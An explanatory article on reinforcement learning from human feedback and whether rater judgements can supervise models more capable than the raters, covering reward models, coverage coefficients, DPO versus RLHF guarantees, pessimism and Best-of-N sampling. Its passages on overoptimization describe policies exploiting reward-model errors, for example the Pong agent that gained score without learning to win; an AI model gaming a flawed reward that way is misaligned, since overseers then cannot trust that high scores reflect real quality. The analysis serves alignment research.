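# Can human feedback cover behaviour more capable than the humans who give it?

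## How models learn from human judgements, and what it means to exceed the judge

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI models on people's judgements of their responses. A person, called a rater, reads two responses to the same request and picks the better one. A developer uses many thousands of these choices to build an automatic score, then trains the model to produce responses that score well. The method became widely known with ChatGPT. Developers use it mostly for qualities that nobody knows how to write down as a formula, such as helpfulness or tone.

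All of this assumes that the rater can tell which response is better. Suppose the two responses are programs of several thousand lines, written for a task the rater could not have done. Both run, but one loses data when two users save at the same moment. The rater reads as much as time allows and prefers the program with the clearer comments, which may or may not be the sound one. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) imagine a more extreme case, in which a model writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. People could not reliably tell whether such code follows the user's intentions or is safe to run. What the model would learn from their choices depends on how those choices are used in training.

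### From comparisons to a trained model

The standard recipe comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The researchers began with GPT-3, which had only learned to continue text. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. The resulting model served as the reference policy, which is the policy before any training on preferences. A policy is the model seen as a rule that gives each prompt a probability distribution over responses.

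Next, the researchers sampled between four and nine responses to each prompt, mostly from models at this imitation stage, and asked a contractor to rank them. A ranking of nine responses provides 36 pairwise comparisons as labels.

To turn comparisons into scores, the recipe relies on a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It supposes that each response y to a prompt x has a hidden score r(x, y), and that the chance of a rater preferring response A to response B depends only on the gap between their scores:

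P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(x, A)) / [exp(r(x, A)) + exp(r(x, B))]

If two options have equal scores, the formula gives a 50% chance that the judge prefers either one. If one scores a point higher, its chance rises to about 73%, and a three-point lead raises it to about 95%. Elo ratings in chess use the same idea, with the difference between two players' points predicting how often one beats the other. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) drew that comparison in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, where they applied the formula to simulated robots and Atari games.

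The reward model is a second neural network, usually a language model altered to output a single number. Training adjusts it to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under the formula, which means minimizing the average of −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)). The logistic function σ converts the difference between the two rewards into a probability. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) still starts from this loss.

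The fit depends only on differences between scores, so adding ten points to every score changes nothing. The hidden score belongs to the raters, and *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) calls it "the human's implicit reward function". This section uses "rater reward" for that score and "true reward" for how good a response really is by the standard that matters, whether or not a rater can see it. The formula copes well with raters who make random mistakes. Christiano and colleagues built in a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, and the InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. But if raters consistently prefer the worse of two responses, the best-fitting scores rank the worse response higher, and more comparisons only estimate that mistaken preference more precisely.

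In the last step the model generates fresh responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. The quantity to maximize is

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where the average runs over responses from the policy π under training. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far π has moved from the reference policy π_ref: the average, over responses from π, of log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]. The number β sets the price of moving. Ouyang and colleagues added this penalty to limit overoptimization, in which a policy keeps gaining on the reward model while its true reward falls. The reward model is only an estimate, and the estimate is most trustworthy near the responses that raters judged.

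The best policy under this objective gives each response a probability proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). If β is 1 and one response scores two points above another, the ratio of their probabilities is about seven times what it was under the reference policy. A response that has zero probability under the reference policy stays at zero, however good it is. Some methods, such as direct preference optimization (DPO), start from the same objective but adjust the policy directly from the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

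Preference training is now one of several stages that follow once a model has learned to predict text. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, places it between training on example answers and a newer stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks a mathematical answer or runs the model's code against tests. This newer stage works without a rater for each response, but only on tasks with checkable answers. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, point out that open-ended questions, creative writing and much of the work AI agents do have no such answers. Much of the training on those tasks still has to rely on human judgement, either directly or through a reward model.

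### Offline and online data

*Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls preference training offline when the developer collects all the comparisons beforehand, and online when the developer keeps collecting them as the policy changes. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) describes online training as a series of rounds. In each round, the current policy produces responses, raters compare them, and the developer updates both the reward model and the policy. InstructGPT mixed the two approaches, with most of its comparisons coming from models trained only to imitate and some from policies that had already been through reinforcement learning.

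Song and colleagues use "online" more loosely, for any method that samples from the current policy during training, even if all the human labels were collected before training began. This can mislead, because in that case the reward model scores the new responses but no rater has seen them, so the human data is still offline.

Christiano and colleagues trained some agents on Atari games with comparisons gathered only at the start, and others with comparisons gathered throughout training. In Pong, a table-tennis game, the agent with early labels sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and it played endless volleys that repeated the same movements. The early clips had taught the reward model only part of what counts in Pong, so its scores misled the agent once the agent improved enough to reach situations unlike those clips. The example is small and old, but it is unusually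 clean because the labels came from the game's own score, so rater mistakes cannot explain the failure.

### What exceeding a rater can mean

When people say a model "surpasses its raters", they can mean at least three different things, which create very different difficulties for training.

Human feedback can train a model to do things its raters can't do themselves, provided they can check the results. This was the method's original attraction for Christiano and colleagues, who wanted to train on tasks where a person can recognise the desired behaviour but not demonstrate it. In their best-known case, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time. Nobody on the team could have made the robot flip by controlling its joints by hand, and it is not obvious how to write a formula for a good backflip, but anyone can see whether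 the robot landed upright. The fact that a model outperforms its raters at a task is therefore not in itself an objection to RLHF.

Checking an answer is usually much easier than producing one, because producing a good answer means searching through a huge number of candidates, most of them bad, while checking means examining only one. Jan Leike, who has led alignment work at OpenAI and Anthropic, gives the example of a software bug in his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. Finding a bug in a large program is hard, but confirming it is easy once somebody names the line and the input that makes it fail. He thinks the principle holds very widely, in sport and smartphone shopping as well as in computer science, but he grants exceptions. Signing your own name takes a second, for example, but even a careful examiner may be unable to tell whether a signature is genuine.

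The bug example is also weaker than it looks. A rater can easily confirm a bug that somebody has pointed out, but approving a program means judging that no serious bug is left. That requires searching through everything that could go wrong, which is much closer to the work of writing the program properly. Leike acknowledges that a reviewer who confirms every reported bug might still not find all the problems. Checking a backflip is much easier than producing one, but how much easier it is to check a long program than to write it depends greatly on what the check has to rule out.

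Raters can check some work only with effort or help. A contractor with ten minutes will not find a flaw in a long proof that a specialist might find in a week. Christiano and colleagues showed their raters clips of one or two seconds, and raters took three to five seconds on average to answer. In one game, Qbert, the agent trained on real human feedback never got past the first level, and they suspected that such short clips were confusing to judge. Longer clips gave raters more context but took more time. Yang and colleagues describe the same problem with current models, which reason at greater length and do tasks with more steps, so each human evaluation costs more. They add that when tasks are near or beyond expert difficulty, evaluators may need a model's help to spot errors at all. People can reach the right verdict in these cases, but whether the training data contains it depends partly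 on the budget and partly on whether the help is trustworthy.

Finally, a model may produce work that the rater would misjudge even with more time. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, defines "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks" as those that lack clear criteria for evaluation and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Errors that raters share do not average out over many comparisons, as random errors do. The robot experiments included a mild example of something raters could not judge. The original tasks penalized large torques, the twisting forces at a robot's joints. Torque does not show on a video clip, so Christiano and colleagues removed the penalty. They could do that because it was their benchmark, but a developer who needs software without security holes cannot drop that requirement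 just because raters cannot see the holes.

These boundaries depend on the rater. A student may misjudge a proof that one professor needs an afternoon to check and another understands at once.

### Harder tasks, the same raters

Leike likes to draw the problem as a graph. One line shows the difficulty of the tasks models can do, which rises as AI progresses. The other shows the hardest task people can reliably evaluate without help, which stays flat because human ability does not improve when models do. He expects RLHF to start failing around the point where the lines cross.

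Leike's own reports give a rough idea of how close models were to surpassing their human judges at different dates. In July 2024, Leike (2024) wrote in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that people hired to evaluate chatbot responses could usually tell good from bad, and would become weak supervisors only later. In January 2026, he wrote in *Alignment is not solved* that models "aren't really superhuman yet" and that people could still read and understand their outputs. Later in 2026, models surpassed the experts in some fields, most visibly in mathematics, where they have proved results that specialists had pursued without success for decades.

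The graph simplifies by using a single scale of difficulty, but the hardest things to produce are not always the hardest to judge. A proof checker, a program that verifies each step, can confirm a proof that no mathematician could have come up with. Policy advice may read as if any graduate could have written it, and it can still be years before anyone knows whether it was sound. The lines therefore cross at different times in different fields, perhaps earliest where the model's work looks least impressive.

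How soon they cross in the fields that matter most is disputed. Leike argues that research on making AI safe is easier to evaluate than to produce, so people could supervise a model that is somewhat better at it than they are. Bowkis and colleagues count much of the same research among the tasks that people systematically misjudge, and expect it to contain errors that nobody detects. Leike's 2026 essay gives their view some support. He reports little progress on hard fuzzy tasks after much of a year's work on them, and does not really know why.

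For human judgements to train a model well beyond its raters, then, two conditions must hold. First, the data must cover the responses that the trained policy ends up giving, which means raters have judged either those responses or others from which their quality follows. (Theorists measure coverage by comparing how probable a response is under the policy and under the data.) Second, the judgements must be right, meaning that the rater reward ranks these responses as the true reward would. Either condition can fail while the other holds. The Pong agent's judge made no errors, but the set of clips was too narrow, and labelling the agent's later play fixed the problem. The torque example fails the second condition because even if raters saw every movement the robot will ever make, the reward model would learn nothing about the forces unless something visible revealed them.

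## Coverage as a ratio of probabilities, and the guarantees built on it

Coverage had a mathematical definition long before language models were trained on preferences. It comes from offline reinforcement learning, where a program has to find a good policy from a fixed record of past decisions, such as a log of the routes a controller chose for warehouse robots. A new policy will often make choices that the old one rarely made. Suppose the old controller sent one trip in a hundred down the right-hand aisle, and the new policy sends every trip there. The ratio of the two frequencies is 100, so if the log is misleading about that aisle, the mistake counts a hundred times as heavily as it did for the old controller. The largest such ratio measures how badly the data covers the new policy.

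### From warehouse logs to language models

This largest ratio is the concentrability coefficient. *The Impact of Data Distribution on Q-learning with Function Approximation* (2021) traces it to papers by Rémi Munos from 2003 and 2005. Later work usually cites the version that Munos and Csaba Szepesvári published in 2008. They studied fitted value iteration, a method that estimates how much future reward each situation offers and refines the estimates in rounds. Their theorem, as *On Effective Scheduling of Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) restates it, limits the reward lost after enough rounds to

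[2γ / (1 − γ)²] · C^(1/p) · d + ε

Here d is the fitting error remaining on the data, C is the coefficient, and ε is a small allowance for sampling noise. The exponent p sets how the errors are averaged. For squared errors p is 2, so C appears as its square root. The discount factor γ, which is below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

Munos and Szepesvári averaged the ratio over future steps. Chen and Jiang (2019), in *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, use a simpler definition, in which C is a number such that

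ν(s, a) / μ(s, a) ≤ C for every state s and action a

μ is the frequency of the pair (s, a) in the data, and ν is the frequency with which any policy could produce that pair at some step. The number of samples the method needs is proportional to C.

In preference training, the state is the prompt x and the action is usually the whole response y, so the ratio becomes π(y|x)/μ(y|x), where μ is the distribution the rated responses came from. Song and colleagues take μ to be the reference policy π_ref for most of their analysis. If the reference policy gives a particular proof in one answer out of a thousand and the trained policy gives it in half of its answers, the ratio for that proof is 500.

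### Three conditions of different strength

How demanding a coverage condition is depends on which policies it applies to. Global coverage applies to all of them:

π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ≤ C_glo for every policy π, prompt x and response y

This condition is very hard to meet. It must hold for every policy, including one that always gives the response y. The ratio for that policy is 1/π_ref(y|x), so the reference policy must give every possible response a probability of at least 1/C_glo. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 different responses of 100 tokens. At least one of them must have a probability of about 10^−470 or less, so C_glo must be about 10^470 or more.

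KL-ball coverage applies only to policies within a chosen KL divergence of the reference policy:

π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ≤ C_kl for every policy π with KL(π ‖ π_ref) ≤ ε_kl

Single-policy coverage applies to one target, usually the best policy π*:

π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ≤ C* for every prompt x and response y

Global coverage implies KL-ball coverage, because the policies in the ball are a subset of all policies. KL-ball coverage implies single-policy coverage if π* lies inside the ball. Neither converse holds. *Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration* (2020) gives an example with two actions, where the data contains plenty of the good action and little or none of the bad one. Learning a good policy from this data should be easy, and single-policy coverage is excellent, but global coverage fails because some policy chooses the bad action. The idea of single-policy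 coverage is older than the name. *On the Performance Bounds of some Policy Search Dynamic Programming Algorithms* (2013) points out that Sham Kakade and John Langford proposed an algorithm in 2002 whose guarantee depended only on the mismatch with the situations that the best policy visits.

The KL ball is a compromise that fits current practice, since developers already penalize KL divergence, but a policy with a small divergence can still have a very large ratio on some answers. Suppose a trained policy gives a certain answer 1% of the time, and this answer is a million times as likely as it was under the reference policy. The KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio over the trained policy's answers, so this answer adds only about 0.14 to it. At a KL divergence of 1, the same answer could be about 10^43 times as likely as before. Song and colleagues acknowledge this problem and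 assume that C_kl is reasonably small.

The KL penalty automatically limits the single-policy coverage ratio. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the policy that best trades reward against a penalty of strength β makes no response more than e^(1/β) times as likely as the reference policy does. *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions* (Liu, 2026) gives the general form of this limit, which holds for text because each token leads to a known next state. The limit is about 22,000 at β = 0.1 and about 485 million at β = 0.05. A developer can therefore always get a well-covered target by raising β, but only because doing so moves the target closer to the reference policy.

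### How the coefficient enters the guarantee

Song and colleagues argue in three steps. Let r be the reward behind the raters' labels, r̂ the reward model's estimate of it, and e = r − r̂ the error. J(π) is the KL-penalized objective with r as the reward, and the learned policy π̂ maximizes the same objective with r̂ instead of r.

By the reward model's scores, π̂ does at least as well as π*. So π* can only be ahead in terms of r if the reward model underrates the responses of π* or overrates those of π̂. Written out, with y₁ drawn from π* and y₂ from π̂,

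J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ average of [e(x, y₁) − e(x, y₂)]

An average never exceeds the corresponding root mean square, so the right-hand side is at most

√(average of [e(x, y₁) − e(x, y₂)]²)

This average still runs over responses from π* and π̂, where nobody has measured the error. The coefficient makes it possible to switch to the data. Each response is at most C times as likely under π* or π̂ as under π_ref, so each pair is at most C² times as likely. If the reward model's mean squared error on reference responses is ε, the squared difference averages at most 2ε over pairs of such responses, and therefore

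J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ √(C² · 2ε) = C√(2ε)

The guarantee is thus an error measured on the data, multiplied by a coefficient for changing the policy. The data must cover π̂ as well as π*, because π̂ is chosen using the reward model and may give high probability to responses that the model overrates.

Song and colleagues state the result separately for the two kinds of training. For DPO, their Theorem 4.1 gives

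J(π*) − J(π_DPO) = O(C_glo · √ε)

where O(…) means "up to a constant factor". For RLHF with a separate reward model, Theorem 4.2 gives

J(π*) − J(π_RLHF) ≤ O(C_kl · √ε), with ε_kl = 2R′/β

where R′ is the largest score, positive or negative, that the reward model can output. The difference is in which coefficient appears. RLHF samples responses from the policy during training and charges the KL penalty on those samples, which keeps the final policy inside a ball of radius 2R′/β. DPO applies its penalty only to stored responses, so nothing in its loss holds the policy inside any ball, and the proof has to fall back on global coverage.

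### What the numbers come to

If the coverage coefficient C is one million and the mean squared error ε is 0.0001, the reward model is typically off by 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, which would be remarkably accurate for a model fitted to human choices. The bound on lost reward, C√ε, is then 1,000,000 × 0.01 = 10,000. No policy can lose more than 1 point on this scale, so the bound rules out no possible loss.

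Some of the excess comes from the proof, which counts the coefficient once for each response in the pair. Bounding the errors on the two responses separately gives 2√(Cε), which is 20 with the same numbers and just as uninformative. The bound cannot be tightened much further. A reward model with a mean squared error of 0.0001 may be exactly right about 9,999 of every 10,000 reference responses and wrong by a full point about the remaining one. If training leads the policy to produce only that kind of response, its coefficient is 10,000 and its average error is 1. At a coefficient of 10,000 or more, this level of accuracy on the data is therefore compatible with complete failure.

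Collecting more data helps only slowly. In the lemma that Song and colleagues use, ε shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of comparisons. With a coefficient of one million, reducing C√ε to 0.1 would take ten billion times as many comparisons, and even the tighter form would need 40,000 times as many.

A coefficient of one million is also modest for text. If training makes each token of a response 1.05 times as likely, for example by raising its probability from 40% to 42%, this small change compounds over 1,000 tokens to 1.05^1000, or about 10^21. In practice, some tokens become more likely and others less, so the ratios partly cancel, but training systematically pushes them up for the responses it favours.

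Measured divergences also imply large coefficients, because the largest ratio is always at least e^KL. In 2024, Song and colleagues trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters to write summaries of at most 53 tokens, and the DPO version had a KL divergence of about 45 from its reference policy. If the rated responses came from that reference policy, as the theorems assume, the coefficient was at least 3 × 10^19. Their variant, HyPO, adds a KL penalty on fresh samples from the policy and needs no new ratings. It reduced the divergence to about 27, which still implies a coefficient of at least 5 × 10^11.

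In some problems theorists can avoid this explosion by measuring coverage one step at a time. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) describes the coefficient for whole sequences of actions as much larger than the one for individual states and actions. In the warehouse, many routes pass through the same spot, so a log can cover that spot well even if it contains few complete copies of any one route. In text, however, the state is everything written so far, and two different beginnings never merge, so by the last token the step-by-step ratio equals the ratio for the whole response.

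### How DPO can drift onto responses nobody rated

Song and colleagues also give a counterexample showing that DPO itself, and not only their proof, relies on global coverage. It has one prompt and three possible responses, y₁, y₂ and y₃. The reference policy never produces y₃, so raters only compare y₁ and y₂.

Suppose that y₁ and y₂ are equally good, that the reference policy gives each half the time, and that β is 0.1. The best policy is then the reference policy itself. DPO has no separate reward model, but every policy implies one, in which a response's reward is β · log(π/π_ref) plus a constant. A policy that gives y₁ and y₂ 45% of the time each, and y₃ the remaining 10%, has implied rewards for y₁ and y₂ that are both too low by about 0.01, a mean squared error of about 0.0001. The policy is excellent by the only measure available on the data. But one answer in ten is a response no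 rater has seen, and since the reference policy gives that response zero probability, the KL divergence is infinite and J is minus infinity.

The change would not affect the DPO loss, which depends on the ratio between the probabilities of y₁ and y₂. That ratio is the same as before, and would stay the same even if y₃ made up 99% of the answers. RLHF avoids this problem because its penalty applies to the answers the policy samples, which keeps the probability of y₃ at zero. Song and colleagues grant that RLHF would fail in the same way if the reward model could give y₃ an infinite score, but they assume it can't. This assumption is reasonable, since developers routinely clip or rescale rewards.

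The counterexample proves that such a policy is consistent with accurate learning on the data, but not that DPO training will find it. Language models also give every response at least a tiny probability, so in practice the divergence would be large but finite. Still, the drift is easy to produce in simulation. With 500 unrelated responses, half of them covered by the data, Song and colleagues found that DPO raised the average probability of the uncovered half. Some of those responses may have been better than anything in the data, but the data contained no evidence about which.

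### Pessimism and its price

Both theorems need more than single-policy coverage because the learned policy can end up wherever the reward model overestimates the reward. Pessimism is a way to prevent this. For each policy, the learner works out the range of values that are plausible given the data, then picks the policy whose lowest plausible value is highest.

The proof that this needs only single-policy coverage is short. Suppose each policy's true value lies within its range. The learner chooses the policy whose range has the highest bottom, so the chosen policy's true value is at least the bottom of the range for π*. That bottom is below the true value of π* by at most the width of the range. The loss is therefore at most the width of the range for π*, and uncertainty about other policies does not affect this bound.

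Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, did this for preference data, assuming the reward is a weighted sum of known features. Their learner fits the weights to the comparisons, keeps all statistically plausible weights, and scores each policy by the least favourable of them. The loss shrinks as 1/√n with n comparisons, multiplied by a coefficient for the target policy alone. They also constructed a problem with four responses in which a learner that uses only the best-fitting weights loses at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons it has, while the pessimistic learner's loss goes to zero.

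*Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) extended the approach to general classes of reward functions. The proof first bounds the error of the fitted model and then applies pessimism to what remains uncertain. However, the algorithm has to search over all plausible reward functions, and Song and colleagues call it intractable at the scale of language models.

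Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, found a cheaper route. They measure coverage by the average ratio,

C^π = average of π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) over responses from π

and penalize the χ² (chi-squared) divergence, which grows with this average. Consider again the policy that gives one answer in a hundred a million times as often as before. Its KL divergence is only about 0.13, but its average ratio is about 10,000, so a χ² penalty reacts strongly where a KL penalty barely reacts. The resulting method changes one line of DPO. Its guarantee is that the learned policy competes with the best policy that the data covers sufficiently, and is never much worse than the reference policy.

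These papers differ on whether the ordinary KL penalty already provides enough pessimism. Zhu and colleagues saw their analysis as justifying the penalty in InstructGPT. Huang and colleagues argue that the penalty is too weak, and Song and colleagues conjectured that standard RLHF cannot give a meaningful guarantee under single-policy coverage. Liu partly answers the question by showing that, when β is small and many actions are rare in the data, a learner that takes its estimates at face value can lose a constant fraction of the achievable reward even though the data covers the target well, while a pessimistic learner does not. This result assumes observed numerical rewards, so it does not settle the case of comparisons, but it supports the view that the KL penalty protects a learner only when the penalty is strong.

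This protection can also make a learner reject a better answer because it is unfamiliar, which matters a great deal for a model that is supposed to outperform its raters. Suppose the data puts the value of a familiar answer between 0.55 and 0.65, and that of an unfamiliar answer between 0.3 and 1. The unfamiliar answer is in fact worth 0.9. A pessimistic learner compares the lower ends of the ranges, 0.55 and 0.3, and gives the familiar answer. The guarantee permits this, because it allows a loss as large as the width of the range for the better answer, which is 0.7. Caution is still reasonable, because when there are hundreds of unfamiliar answers to choose from, the reward model quite likely overrates the one with the highest estimate.

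But pessimism, which Zhu and colleagues describe as penalizing rarely seen responses, treats a response that is rare because it is nonsense the same way as one that is rare because no earlier model was good enough to write it. If the best policy produces mostly rarely seen responses, its coverage coefficient is huge, and the guarantee of competing with the best policy the data covers only guarantees competing with something much less capable.

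Wagenmaker and Pacchiano (2022), in *Leveraging Offline Data in Online Reinforcement Learning*, call such guarantees unverifiable, because the learner may return a nearly optimal policy without any way of confirming that it is nearly optimal. A developer can compute the ratio between the probabilities that the trained policy and the reference policy give any response, but the coefficient in the guarantee depends on the best policy, which nobody has.

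### What a large coefficient proves

A bound of 10,000 on a scale of 0 to 1 means that the theorem offers no guarantee, but training could still succeed. If raters cared only about whether a summary had fewer than 50 words, a reward model could learn this rule from almost any collection of summaries. It would then score every possible summary correctly, including ones with a ratio of 10^21, so the coefficient would multiply an error of zero.

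Bounds based on the probability ratio allow for the worst case, in which the reward model is wrong exactly where the new policy goes. *When is Realizability Sufficient for Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2022) instead defines concentrability by how many times larger the squared error can be on the policy's own states and actions than on the data, for any function the learner might fit. This ratio of errors can be small even when the ratio of probabilities is extremely large. Similarly, *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) uses a coefficient based on the features of responses, which never exceeds the probability ratio and may be far below it. Coverage theorems do not establish whether real reward models generalize well enough to benefit.

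Some results show that coverage is necessary, each in a particular sense. Chen and Jiang consider a tree in which a policy makes a series of choices and receives a reward only at the end. Every ending gives a reward with probability one half, except for one that does so slightly more often. Finding that ending takes a number of samples on the order of the number of endings, even if the learner can choose the most favourable data distribution. With two choices at each of 50 steps, there are about 10^15 endings. Text generation branches in the same way, but good answers to a question usually resemble each other in some respects. The endings in this tree have nothing in common, so trying one doesn't help the learner judge another. The proof therefore rules out learning only when there is neither coverage nor generalization.

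For preference data, Kim and colleagues prove a lower bound on the error of any method that learns only from comparisons of the reference policy's responses. In their hard case, the best policy spreads its answers almost evenly over d responses, while the reference policy nearly always gives the same one. Comparisons among the others are so rare that, for large n, the KL divergence between the best policy and the learned one is at least of the order of C/n after n comparisons. The number of comparisons therefore has to grow with the coverage coefficient C. The bound applies only to offline data. If raters can judge fresh responses from each new policy, coverage improves from round to round, and the learner needs the large number of comparisons mainly to get started.

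*On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (2026) describes single-policy coverage as necessary and sufficient in its setting, where the learner chooses among separate options under a KL penalty. The necessity claim, like the other lower bounds, is about the hardest problem in a family. A developer who knows only that the coverage coefficient is large has no guarantee of success, but their problem might be one of the easier ones.

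### The reward that produces the labels

All the guarantees for preference data described here assume that the reward behind the raters' choices is also the right measure of the final policy. This assumption is easy to miss because it is built into the notation. The same symbol, usually r*, appears in both the Bradley–Terry formula that generates the raters' choices and the objective used to evaluate the final policy. Zhu and colleagues call r* the "ground-truth reward provided by a human". Huang and colleagues generate the labels from r* and then define the policy's "true expected reward" as the average of the same r*. Kim and colleagues assume an exact source of feedback that chooses according to r*.

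Theorists make other assumptions as well. *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (2025), for example, assumes realizability, meaning that the class of reward functions the learner can fit includes the right one. Huang and colleagues also drop the assumption that a single reward explains all preferences, which allows for raters who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. They prove that no algorithm can then achieve a guarantee based on single-policy coverage alone. They still measure success by the raters' preferences.

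The theorems use r* for both the rater reward in the formula for the labels and the true reward in the objective, and they hold because the two are the same function. The error ε measures how far the reward model is from the function that produced the labels, so it can be zero even if the raters are consistently wrong. If ε is zero and every response is covered, the theorems guarantee a policy that is best by the rater reward.

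## Reaching answers that are rare in the data or absent from it

To outperform its raters, a model usually has to give answers that its reference policy rarely gave or that nobody rated. Rare answers appear if the developer samples often enough, but the difficulty is recognising them. An answer missing from the data can get a sensible score only through features it shares with answers that raters compared.

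### Rare answers and repeated sampling

The simplest way to exploit a rare answer is Best-of-N, which means sampling N responses and keeping the one that a scorer ranks highest. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, worked out what a model needs for this to succeed. They compare the model π̂ with a target policy π that does the task well, and define the coverage profile as

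Cov_N(π ‖ π̂) = the probability, for a response y drawn from π, that π(y|x) / π̂(y|x) ≥ N

This is the share of the target's answers that are at least N times rarer under the model.

The concentrability coefficient is the largest ratio of a response's probability under the target to its probability under the model, so a single response can make it very large. The coverage profile also accounts for how often the target produces responses with large ratios. If one in a thousand of the target's responses is 10^21 times rarer under the model, the coefficient is at least 10^21, but those responses add only 0.001 to the profile.

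For tasks where an answer either succeeds or fails, Chen, Huang and colleagues prove that Best-of-N with about N samples falls short of the target policy's success rate by an amount of the order of Cov_N. A good coverage profile is therefore sufficient for Best-of-N to work, and in the hardest cases it is also necessary. (Where many different answers are correct, a model can succeed with ones that the target never gives.)

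If a model gives the correct answer to a problem once in 10,000 samples on average, the chance that 10,000 samples include it at least once is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000, or about 63%. With 30,000 samples, the chance is about 95%.

The correct answer must then be found among the samples, and the theorem assumes a scorer that does this without error. If the scorer instead accepts every correct answer but also one wrong answer in 1,000, ten thousand draws yield about ten accepted wrong answers for each accepted right one. A developer who picks at random among the accepted answers is then right about 9% of the time. Drawing a million samples hardly changes this, because the numbers of accepted wrong and right answers grow in the same proportion. People can't do the sorting by hand either, because a rater who compares two responses at a time would see the correct answer about once in 5,000 comparisons.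 The reward model therefore has to do it, which makes overoptimization a danger.

The theory also assumes that the pre-training data covers the task. Chen, Huang and colleagues treat the pre-training text as samples from a distribution in which correct answers make up at least some fixed share, 10% in their example. Suppose that only a fraction ε of the text's answers are more than N/10 times rarer under the model than in the text. Even if all of those answers are correct, they make up at most a fraction 10ε of the correct answers, so Best-of-N fails about 10ε of the time. The coverage assumption is reasonable for school mathematics. But for a task that no person has ever done, human text does not contain complete correct answers at any such rate, so the theorem gives no guarantee.

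Where the assumption holds, learning to predict text gives better coverage than the training loss suggests. A KL divergence of D between the text and the model guarantees only that

Cov_N ≤ D / log(N/e)

If D is 2, bringing this bound down to 0.1 takes more than a billion samples, and D tends to grow with the length of the answer. But when Chen, Huang and colleagues trained models on a graph-reasoning task, the coverage profile did not grow with length, even though the divergence did. Coverage sometimes worsened late in training while the divergence was still improving, so a developer cannot infer coverage from the loss alone.

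### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

Best-of-N can only select from what a model already produces. Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning can do more than select. The cleanest evidence comes from training with verifiable rewards, where rater mistakes cannot affect the reward. The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k samples is correct.

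Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after such training on mathematics, code and problems with images. In one run they trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 2,000 competition mathematics problems. Pass@1 on those problems rose from 9.9% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell from 67.2% to 64.3%. On 821 similar problems held back from training, pass@1 rose from 10.2% to 28.3% and pass@256 fell from 69.1% to 63.9%. The trained model was far more likely to solve a problem in a single attempt, but the base model (the model before this training) solved more problems when each model had 256 attempts per problem.

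The individual problems fit the same pattern. Of the 30 questions in the AIME 2024 mathematics contest, the base model solved 23 at least once, and the trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a block of about 50 programming problems, however, the trained model solved 20, including one that its starting model had missed. The base model's successes do not seem to be lucky guesses. Yue and colleagues read its reasoning on the 25 hardest problems it solved in GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them.

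They conclude that the training makes correct answers more frequent but adds none that the base model could not sample. Distillation, in which a model imitates a stronger model's solutions, did raise pass@k at every k they tested. This is expected, because the stronger model supplies new answers. But distillation needs a stronger model to imitate, so it is little use for training a model more capable than any that exists.

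One reply was that training had been too short. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer and improved its performance by 14.7% in mathematics, 13.9% in coding and 54.8% in logic puzzles. The training included periodic resets of the reference policy, which let the policy move further than the KL penalty would otherwise allow. These gains do not settle the dispute on their own, because Yue and colleagues also found large gains in single-attempt accuracy. ProRL, another study of prolonged training, is more relevant. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) cites it as evidence that training can widen the range of solvable problems where the base model starts out weak.

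For a stricter test, Sun and colleagues then adapted Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game about building factories that sort robots, into a programming language that no model could have seen. On one family of puzzles in this language, Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of 100 test problems in 128 attempts each. After reinforcement learning, it solved all of them.

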